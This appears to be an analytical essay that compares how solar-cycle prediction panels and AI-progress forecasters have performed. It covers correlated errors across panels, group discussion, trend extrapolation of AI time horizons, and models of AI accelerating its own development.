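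Still, the median expert's forecasts were too low, as in the 2022 tournament, even though the institute had given LEAP's panelists historical figures and tied part of their pay to accuracy. The top quarter of superforecasters did better on programming, forecasting at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030. The institute plans to use questions like these to find the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about the longer term.

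### When AI will match the superforecasters

In early 2026 the institute published a round that covered AI's forecasting ability. The panelists predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the summary left out the doubts in the full report. Superforecasters had pointed out that their side's score came from a single exercise in 2024, and that many questions concerned weather, sport and financial data, where machines have an advantage. They had also noted that with new systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually win by luck. Many who gave an early date for the milestone thought it would mean little.

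Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, and the article ends with an advertisement for its subscription service. Its complaint is partly fair, since predicting that AI will pass a particular test is different from predicting that it will be better at forecasting. However, the institute's summary did describe the milestone's significance as "debated", and it reported the dates correctly.

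AI then came close to the milestone much sooner than any group's median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which come from public prediction platforms. Good Judgment had cited the superforecasters' lead on these same questions a few months earlier. The institute cautioned that it had extrapolated the comparison from 2024 data and that the results suggested a tie rather than a win for AI.

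Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters normally work. It also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices they were given. Dominus (2026) tested this suspicion on the 11 August leaderboard. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 had scored worse than the market price on market questions, and none had beaten it once the test allowed for the number of forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. Neither AI systems nor superforecasters have clearly shown that they add anything to the market on those questions.

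Metaculus runs a separate comparison that avoids the frozen baseline. Each season it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on new questions. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that the professionals were winning "by a large margin", but this was no longer true by spring 2026.

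### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

In the LEAP rounds of May to July 2026, panelists used the disputed scenarios as assumptions, predicting harms and benefits once for slow progress by 2030 and once for rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected that with rapid progress American life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100, against 85 with slow progress, and rich economies would grow by 5% in 2050, more than twice their recent rate.

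Nobody will be able to check these comparisons in full. If progress is rapid, the forecasts that assumed slow progress will never have an outcome, and policymakers care about the difference between the two scenarios. AI forecasters have the same gap in their record. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the abilities researchers still have to test.

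The risk round also shows that whether an event counts toward a forecast can depend on a definition. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models closed to all foreign nationals. The institute did not count the order because both models had already been released.

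## Why agreement within a panel did not signal accuracy

The experts and the superforecasters on the AI panel agreed closely about time horizons, at 3.4 and 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, and one model nearly reached both figures before the survey closed. Solar physicists have had similar experiences. The 2019 panel settled on a preliminary forecast within two months and missed the peak by 29%, while the panel that split in 2007 went on to issue the most accurate forecast of the four. When forecasters agree, their errors must be alike, but the errors can still be large. (All sunspot numbers in this section are Version 2 unless marked otherwise.)

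### What averaging removes

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each has a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Each error can then be split into a part that everyone shares, with variance ρσ², and a part of the forecaster's own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the forecasts leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the individual parts by n, so

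error of the average = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The forecasts differ from each other only in their individual parts, so the standard deviation among them is about

spread = σ√(1 − ρ)

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) traces the first formula to Winkler (1981). The table applies both formulas to a panel of twelve, the size of the official solar panels. The last column uses the formula for correlated results from the discussion of the 2022 tournament.

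| Correlation ρ | Error of the average | Spread among members | Equivalent number of independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29σ | 1.00σ | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.74σ | 0.71σ | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.90σ | 0.45σ | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.98σ | 0.22σ | 1.05 |

The twelve members disagree most when their errors are independent, which is also when their average is most accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they agree to within 0.45σ, but their average is typically off by twice that. A statistician who assumed independent errors and divided the spread by √12 would report an error of 0.13σ, a seventh of the true figure. Adding members would hardly help, because the error of the average can't fall below σ√ρ, which is 0.89σ here.

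Panel members can agree closely because their errors are all small. Astronomers agree about the time of the next eclipse because their predictions are all almost exactly right. The spread of forecasts alone can't show whether members are accurate or share a mistake, so a panel also needs a record of how large its members' past errors were.

The four physical models of Cycle 25 show the effect in real forecasts. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

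(error of the average)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The table applies it to the four models and to all of the roughly 30 studies that Nandy reviewed in 2020, including those four.

| Forecasts of Cycle 25 | Average | Typical individual error | Spread | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four physical models | 110.5 | 52 | 13.5 | 50 |
| Nandy's whole collection | 134 | 47 | 39 | 27 |

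The typical modeller missed by about as much as the typical forecaster in the wider group. But the modellers' forecasts were all too low by similar amounts, so averaging them removed almost none of the error. Forecasts in the wider group varied so much that some were too high, and the errors partly cancelled. The wider group's average missed by only about half as much as the modellers' average.

### Where shared errors come from

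Fernandes says experts make correlated errors because they share sources of information and use similar methods. Both are true of solar physicists, who work from one sunspot record and a short series of polar field measurements, and read the same papers about which methods did well last time.

Sometimes forecasters share an error because of the questionnaire. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024, and the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Anyone who applied a growth rate to the given figure started about a quarter too low, and a larger sample would not have corrected that.

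According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), a plain average also gives too little weight to private information, though it weights shared information correctly. If only one of twelve members knows something important, that knowledge enters the average with a weight of one twelfth. The average works well when nearly everyone has the same information, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox they can all see. Even then, it can't reveal anything that the shared information leaves out.

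Discussion can give one expert's forecast more weight in a panel's average without anyone noticing. In Fernandes's example, three experts forecast 1, 3 and 5, which average 3. If the first two each talk only to the expert who said 5, and everyone adopts the average of their own forecast and those they have heard, the new forecasts are 3, 4 and 3. These average 3.33, because the expert who said 5 now has a weight of four ninths instead of a third. Fernandes finds that this star-shaped network does the most damage among sparsely connected groups, and that there is no harm when everyone talks to the same number of people.

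### The pull of the previous cycle

One likely source of shared error is the strength of recent cycles. Foxon suggests that forecasters overestimated Cycle 24 because Cycles 21 to 23 had been strong, and underestimated Cycle 25 because Cycle 24 had been weak.

The evidence from Cycle 24 is ambiguous. The average forecast in Nandy's collection, about 116 on the Version 1 scale, lies between the long-run average of 114 and the previous peak of 121. Forecasters who ignored the previous cycle and assumed an average one would have been about as wrong.

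Cycle 25 is a better test because the previous peak (116) and the long-run average (179) were far apart. The forecasts in Nandy's list that date from 2016 to 2019 average about 119, almost exactly a repeat of Cycle 24. The historical correlation between successive peaks, 0.35, justifies a much smaller adjustment:

179 − 0.35 × (179 − 116) = 157

The actual peak was 161. The close match between the forecast and the last cycle was partly luck, but forecasters clearly gave that cycle more weight than the past record supports.

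Forecasters who had not yet seen the weak Cycle 24 did better at predicting Cycle 25. Nandy lists eight forecasts of Cycle 25 from 2006 to 2008, which average about 155 with his conversion factor of 1.43. Karak also notes that almost all the forecasts from 2015 to 2021 were too low, unlike those from 2006 and 2007. By Karak's argument, nobody can usefully forecast a cycle so far ahead, so the early forecasters had no special insight. They had no recent weak cycle to copy, and their guesses were fairly near the average cycle.

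The low forecasts also had a physical justification. The polar field at minimum pointed to a peak of 120 to 128, so a forecaster who ignored Cycle 24's height and trusted the best precursor would have predicted a peak almost as low. We can't separate the two influences with a single cycle, and both probably affected many forecasters.

### Whether AI forecasters made the same mistake

AI forecasters who expected slow progress made a related mistake, but it needs a different correction. Solar forecasters gave the latest peak too much weight and would have done better by moving towards the long-run average. AI capabilities have kept rising, so a forecaster who stays close to the current level will repeatedly guess too low. The recent rate of change is usually a better guide.

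The survey for 2025 shows how well people can forecast when they use that rate. Most respondents worked in AI or had studied it, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and the forecasts looked only about a year ahead.

| Test | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
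| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two tests and too high on one. Its largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI's reading of the written explanations suggests that some forecasters did not extrapolate the trend because the test seemed hard and they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

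Extrapolating from past growth can also produce poor forecasts. Many respondents expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple, as it had before. It grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion, while the median forecast was $16 billion. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating trends works for tasks that AI can already do to some degree but fails for tasks it can't yet do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table of AI's abilities that leaves out programming, mathematics and answering questions, all of which mattered greatly nine years later. Nobody was measuring those abilities, so there was no trend line to extend. For such tasks he recommends reasoning from the resources that the human brain needs. This method also has large errors, because his estimate of at least a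 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 depends on a guess about how much computing power it would take to discover the right algorithms.

Others expected growth in time horizons to slow, and the median forecast from LEAP's experts implied that it would do so abruptly after 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that such growth curves eventually flatten but argues that they need not do so just when someone is analysing them. The best guide to when growth will slow is an understanding of what drives it, which AI forecasters have only in part.

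Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by the same team, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The 421 survey respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. AI forecasters therefore don't all err in the same direction, but forecasts that assumed the future would look like the present were usually too low.

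### When discussion helps

Solar cycle prediction panels debate before they agree, and research on groups is mixed on whether they should. Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affected 144 students in Zurich, who sat in groups of twelve. The students estimated facts about geography and crime, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. They answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, each group saw its average answer on two of the six questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

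On the questions where students could see others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's error fell only slightly, if at all. The true value was now nearer the edge of the range of answers, so the range was a worse guide for an outsider. The students also became more confident. But they saw only numbers and could not give reasons, so the experiment is a poor model of a panel that argues about evidence.

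Groups often make more accurate estimates when their members can talk. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports that averaging the answers agreed by several small, separate groups is more accurate than averaging the answers of a large crowd. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 125 groups of four discussed similar questions in chatrooms. Their agreed answers had an error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, against 1.18 for the average of the members' first guesses.

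Some groups traded their first guesses and settled on a number in between, while others broke the problem into parts. A group estimating the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk, for example, might compare it to a 20-storey building and multiply 20 by the number of steps per floor. Groups that broke the problem down tended to have lower errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). In a second experiment, with 240 people, groups told to break the problem down were more accurate than groups told to combine their guesses, which is better evidence that the method improved accuracy.

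Evidence from real forecasting also favours discussion. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) describe tournaments from 2011 to 2015 in which they randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of 10 to 15, and the teams were more accurate in all four years. *Compromising improves forecasting* cites an estimate that about half the benefit of such interaction comes from reducing noise, a quarter from reducing bias and a quarter from sharing information.

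Mellers and colleagues also found a way to gauge how much information team members had in common. If forecasters with different evidence each give an event a 70% chance, their combined evidence justifies a higher figure, so the researchers moved the average forecast closer to 0 or 100%. This helped most with people who had worked alone and less with ordinary teams. Teams of superforecasters didn't need the correction because they had already shared what they knew, so each member's forecast, though good, added little new information to the others.

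Discussion can also make a shared error worse. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in a biased crowd move towards the most common answers, so they appear to agree on a value that may be far from the truth. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* offers a way to reconcile the conflicting studies, because the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* adds that groups gain from discussion only if the members who know most are also the most confident.

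Structured discussion reduces some of these risks. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people judged whether published findings would replicate, received feedback, discussed the evidence and judged again. After the discussion, 80% of them moved towards the right answer, although their moves were on average hardly larger than those in the wrong direction.

Solar cycle panels share the useful features of the successful groups, since their members exchange reasons and examine methods. But discussion reveals little private information because most of the relevant evidence is already published. All the members also join the same discussion. An organiser could instead divide twelve people into three groups and compare their conclusions. That would show how much the outcome depends on who talks to whom, though all three groups would still rely on the same polar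 field measurements.

### One number or a published split

A panel can issue one forecast or publish its disagreement. A single forecast suits users who need a number for a calculation and can rarely judge between rival theories. The 2007 panel published two forecasts, which left these users with no way to choose, and at least one magazine mistook the pair for a compromise.

A split panel reveals doubt that a consensus would hide. Nandy recommends that panels state the basis of their consensus and any disagreements, and cite the research behind both so that others can check it. But even an honest account of the disagreement usually understates the uncertainty, because it doesn't reveal errors that all the members share. A fair compromise is to publish a single central forecast with the spread of the members' forecasts, as LEAP does, and a separate range based on past errors.

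### Ranges from confidence or from past errors

The 2019 panel gave its forecast a range of ±10, and many individual forecasters were just as confident. One tool the panel considered predicted a peak of 92 ± 10, according to *Forecasting the solar cycle using variational data assimilation*. That range ended at 102, below the panel's range of 105 to 125, and the actual peak was above both.

Only three of the 18 ranges from 2016 to 2019 in Nandy's list include the peak of 161, and a fourth ends one point below it. If the ranges were meant to hold the outcome two times in three, about twelve should have included it. The errors were correlated, so the ranges amount to far fewer than 18 independent tests, but Foxon also calls some of the published uncertainties unrealistically low. The abstract of *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a paper on how governments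 should collect expert judgements, lists overconfidence among the main issues.

A panel could instead base its range on earlier panels' errors. The first three missed by 26%, 33% and 10%, a typical error of 25%. Applied to the forecast of 115, that gives a range of 86 to 144, which still excludes the outcome. Doubling the margin, as one would for a 95% range, gives 58 to 172, which includes it.

The objection to this method is that three errors are too few to estimate a typical one, and that a new panel may have better data than the old ones. The wider band also gives a satellite designer little guidance, since it runs from below the weakest cycle on record almost to the average. Still, its width reflects how accurate the panels had been. Designers can plan around a wide range, as Marshall's range for Cycle 25 would have allowed, but they will be unprepared if the outcome falls outside a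 narrow one.

### A fixed forecast or scheduled updates

Updating a forecast helps only when new information has arrived. Karak finds that forecasts of Cycle 24 made in 2009 were no better than earlier ones, and that forecasts of Cycle 25 improved clearly only after 2022, so a panel that met again a year after minimum would have gained little. Updates can also come too late for users who have already launched a satellite or fixed its orbit.

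Members may also refuse to change their minds, or change them for poor reasons. The 1996 panel twice reconsidered its forecast of 160 (Version 1) and kept it. In 1990, the majority lowered its forecast but still thought the peak was to come, when it had already passed.

The case for a schedule is stronger in AI, where new results arrive every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of which kinds of forecaster do best. It reports that machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment had improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Repeated scoring can therefore help some groups learn and show which ones have not. Mellers and colleagues gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, which is possible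 only if people forecast repeatedly and their forecasts are scored.

### Averaging rival models or choosing between them

Nandy objects that there is "no physical meaning" in averaging forecasts from unrelated methods that contradict each other. The 2007 panel is the clearest example. The midpoint of its two forecasts, 90 and 140, was 115 (Version 1), and neither camp thought a cycle of that size was likely. The weak forecast follows from a short solar memory and the strong one from a long memory, and no theory under consideration produced a value of 115.

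The midpoint of two forecasts can be a sensible bet even if the Sun could not produce that value. The actual peak was 82, so the midpoint missed by 33, while the two forecasts missed by 8 and 58. Choosing between them by coin toss would have had a root-mean-square error of 41. By that measure, choosing one forecast would have beaten the midpoint only if the panel had at least a 69% chance of picking the closer one. The panel did pick the closer one two years later, but by then it had seen a late minimum and a very quiet Sun.

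The wider evidence supports averaging as a default. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, calls the simple average surprisingly robust and reports that it beats a forecast picked at random from the crowd. The Forecasting Research Institute found that pooling forecasts in the 2022 tournament made them more accurate, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Averages also suit some users badly. An operator whose satellite would fail in a strong cycle needs to know that such a cycle is possible, and a midpoint hides this.

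Nandy advised assessing only methods with firm physical foundations. That advice would have helped in Cycle 24, when the polar field forecasts beat the average of all methods, but hurt in Cycle 25, when that average beat the physical models.

Combining a panel's forecast with one that fails in different circumstances may work better than either policy. The climatological forecast is the obvious candidate because it uses neither the last cycle nor the polar field. The table gives the errors of the panels, of climatology and of the midpoint between them, on the scale in use when each panel met.

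| Cycle | Panel | Climatology | Midpoint of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | +26% | −30% | −2% |
| 23 | +33% | −6% | +14% |
| 24 | +10% | +39% | +25% |
| 25 | −29% | +11% | −9% |
| **Typical error** | **26%** | **25%** | **15%** |

The midpoint between the panel's forecast and the average has a typical error about two fifths smaller than that of either forecast, and its error stays below both if any one cycle is left out. In three of the four cycles the panel and the average erred in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancelled. This calculation covers only four cycles and was made after the outcomes were known. In Cycle 24 the panel's own forecast was good, and mixing in the average made it worse. But equal weights are the simplest choice, and the panels could have used them from the start. In 2019, this rule would have improved the forecast more than adding a thirteenth member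 who trusted the polar field, even though the rule doesn't take the polar field into account.

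## How far the comparison between the Sun and AI holds

Blending the solar panels' forecasts with the average of all past cycles would have cut their typical error by about two fifths. AI forecasters can't do the same, because AI has no past cycles to average. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two forecasting records, so any lesson for AI rests on an analogy between two separate literatures.

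The analogy is sound only for errors whose causes exist in both fields. Some solar errors came from the Sun, such as the random tilt of spot pairs and the poor view of the poles. Others came from the forecasters, who relied on the same evidence, gave recent cycles too much weight and published ranges much narrower than their past errors. AI forecasters can make these human errors too, but the remedies may differ because AI behaves differently from the Sun. (All sunspot numbers in this section are Version 2.)

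### One rising path

A solar forecaster with no information about a future cycle can predict an average one and expect to miss by about 57 points. That error is about the same for the next cycle as for one fifty years away. AI forecasters usually extend a growth rate, and a small error in the rate compounds. If the time horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

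In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of d from 5.5 months to 4 within three months. Forecasts using the two values differ by a factor of 1.8 after one year, about 5.5 after three and 17 after five.

Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. Solar physicists have an obvious one in the numbered solar cycles, but much of the disagreement about AI is over which class to use. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. Counting past cases can't settle which class is right, because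 no earlier technology could do research on improving itself.

### Forecasts that can change the result

A solar cycle forecast doesn't affect the Sun, but AI companies can turn a forecast into a plan. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met the goal according to its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

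OpenAI set the target, built the system and chose the test. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported in November that the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That result may be consistent with meeting OpenAI's target, but an outside panel might not have counted the target as met. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so forecasting that milestone partly means forecasting whether the company will keep to its schedule.

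A forecast about AI can also lead people to delay the event it predicts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems that outperform human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they urge companies to pause or slow down. If companies do so, the milestone will come later and nobody will know whether the original date was right.

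AI forecasters also lack information that other people have. Nobody can measure the magnetic field deep inside the Sun, but AI companies measure their own progress and keep much of the data confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. An AI panel could therefore gain much more private information from discussion than a solar panel, if its members include people from the companies who are free to talk.

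### Quicker tests and a changing scale

Solar forecasters wait about 11 years between results, and Quanta Magazine (2023) links the field's slow progress to that delay. AI forecasters can learn within weeks that something is wrong with their forecasts. The AI Futures Project revised its dates in April, August and November 2026, while the 2019 solar panel never officially revised its forecast. But frequent results are not always independent of each other, as with the results of the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament.

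Official counters have recalibrated the whole sunspot series once, in 2015. AI tests go out of date much faster. Most of the tasks in METR's first time-horizon test took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so the evaluators had to add longer ones as models improved. Such a test gives little information about the ability of models near the top of its range. In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

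The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

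Removing the old factor of 0.6 from the sunspot record changed all the peaks but not the ratios between them. Max Waldmeier's overcounting did change the ratios, because it began partway through the record. The AI equivalent of his overcounting would be a bias that grows with task length, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

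Changes in the measurement scale have already affected AI forecasts. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier, and the first reason they listed was METR's switch to a new version of its test, on which the trend was faster.

### Extending the trend

People who trust trends extend a measured curve, such as METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Solar forecasters do much the same when they extend the early rise of a cycle. That method failed in 1989 because the cycle was about to peak.

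*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of AI time horizons for the end of 2026. In January 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth looked faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative.

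Her January forecast now looks better than she thought in March. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to her median. The match is approximate because METR had changed the tasks and the year was not over.

Other extrapolations were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that his own March 2025 estimate of what a continued trend would bring by the end of 2026 was too slow. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Their accuracy may be partly due to inside information and their control over the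 work.

Long-run trends fell short mainly because progress sped up. Epoch AI found that progress on several capability measures clearly accelerated from 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasters who extended only the recent, faster trend did better than those who used the whole record.

The 1996 solar panel made a similar choice when it preferred recent cycles to the full record, and it was wrong. But a strong solar cycle is only weakly connected to the next, while developers can keep using a better training method in every later model. Recent data therefore deserve more weight in AI forecasts, at least until the new method stops producing gains. Part of the current speed of AI progress may come from companies shifting more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding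 successful attempts, and they can't increase that share forever.

A more serious objection concerns what the trend measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, an extrapolation for 1 September gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

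A gap that large could come partly from the 80% threshold. Suppose that a share q of the jobs people give to an AI agent are impossible as specified, whatever their length. On the remaining jobs, suppose that the odds of success are even at length H and halve whenever the length doubles. Then

80% horizon = H × (0.2 − q) / 0.8

If no tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is a quarter of H. It falls to an eighth of H if 10% are impossible, and to an eightieth if 19% are. The 50% horizon is much steadier, and is still 0.62 of H with 19% impossible. Naam addresses the objection about impossible tasks, and that objection does not remove the gap. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on real work is probably about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

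Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The slower growth matters more than the size of the gap, because forecasters could still use the trend if the gap were constant. But the evidence covers only four months at one company.

### Computing power as a precursor

Solar forecasters who need a prediction long before a cycle begins still rely on precursors such as the Sun's polar field, as Pesnell concluded after Cycle 24. The closest AI equivalent is computing capacity. Companies order chips and build data centres before they train the models that will use them, and more computing power tends to produce better models. An AI forecaster has to predict computing capacity and then estimate how good the resulting models will be, just as a solar forecaster has to predict the polar field and then estimate the strength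 of the cycle.

Forecasters have predicted the computing power that goes into AI fairly well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that growth in computing power was mostly on the scenario's schedule, with one possible exception. The reviewers estimate, though they call the estimate extremely uncertain, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. AI capabilities still grew quickly over that period, so a forecaster who relied on the size of the largest training run would have expected too little progress.

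Forecasting how much capability computing power will produce is the harder step. In March 2025 Todd named four sources of progress: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model answers, and better software around the model. All four kept working as he had expected, but he underestimated the results. Similarly, Upton and Hathaway correctly forecast the polar field for Cycle 25 but underestimated the cycle's peak.

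METR has tried to define a single input that includes better methods as well as more hardware. "Effective compute" measures how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's methods. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds a method that needs half as much, effective compute rises fourfold. The measure's weakness is that it is hard to tell when two very different models perform equally well. No single benchmark can settle that, so METR bases its definition on the judgement of a hypothetical expert panel. The Sun's polar field is also hard to observe, but it has a physical unit, which effective compute lacks.

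Forecasters also disagree about which computing power to count. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the computing power used for experiments likely drove the acceleration. If so, a forecast based on inputs might still have worked, but only if the forecaster had chosen the right input beforehand.

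### Models of AI speeding up AI

The AI Futures Project goes further and models how AI might accelerate its own development, much as the dynamo modellers simulated how one solar cycle produces the next. In its early model, the project assumed that AI could automate coding once it reached a certain time horizon, and estimated when that would happen. It defines coding as automated when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

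The answer depends on the required horizon, the current doubling time, and whether that time gets shorter. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the value in April 2026, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. The 10% figure is only an illustration.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
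|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | October 2031 | April 2030 | September 2028 |
| One year of work | January 2031 | October 2029 | July 2028 |

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years to one and the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Steady doubling would give a date more than a year later than his. The assumption that doublings speed up can account for the difference, but nobody has measured the speedup well. Taken literally, the assumption also makes the time horizon infinite by August 2029.

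The dynamo models had the same weakness in 2006, when a fourfold change in one poorly known number cut the Sun's memory from three cycles to one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth leads to "vastly different predictions". In August they therefore added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

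Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised Lifland and colleagues. A small METR team had spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2^0.8). In August, even their boldest forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

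The table shows how some of the forecasts by trend and by mechanism have come out.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, trend | January 2026 | 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November, on new tasks |
| Todd, trend | March 2025 | Capabilities at the end of 2026 | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
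| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Overall pace of measurable progress | 65% as fast, later revised to about 75% |
| AI Futures Project model | August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November | 1.7, as inferred from METR's estimates |

The project's forecasts were mostly too fast for 2025 and too slow for late 2026. The 2025 results are weak evidence about self-acceleration, because the scenario included little of it before 2027. Some scores also depend on which version of the forecast is used. METR's time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's intended curve, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team first published, which contained an error.

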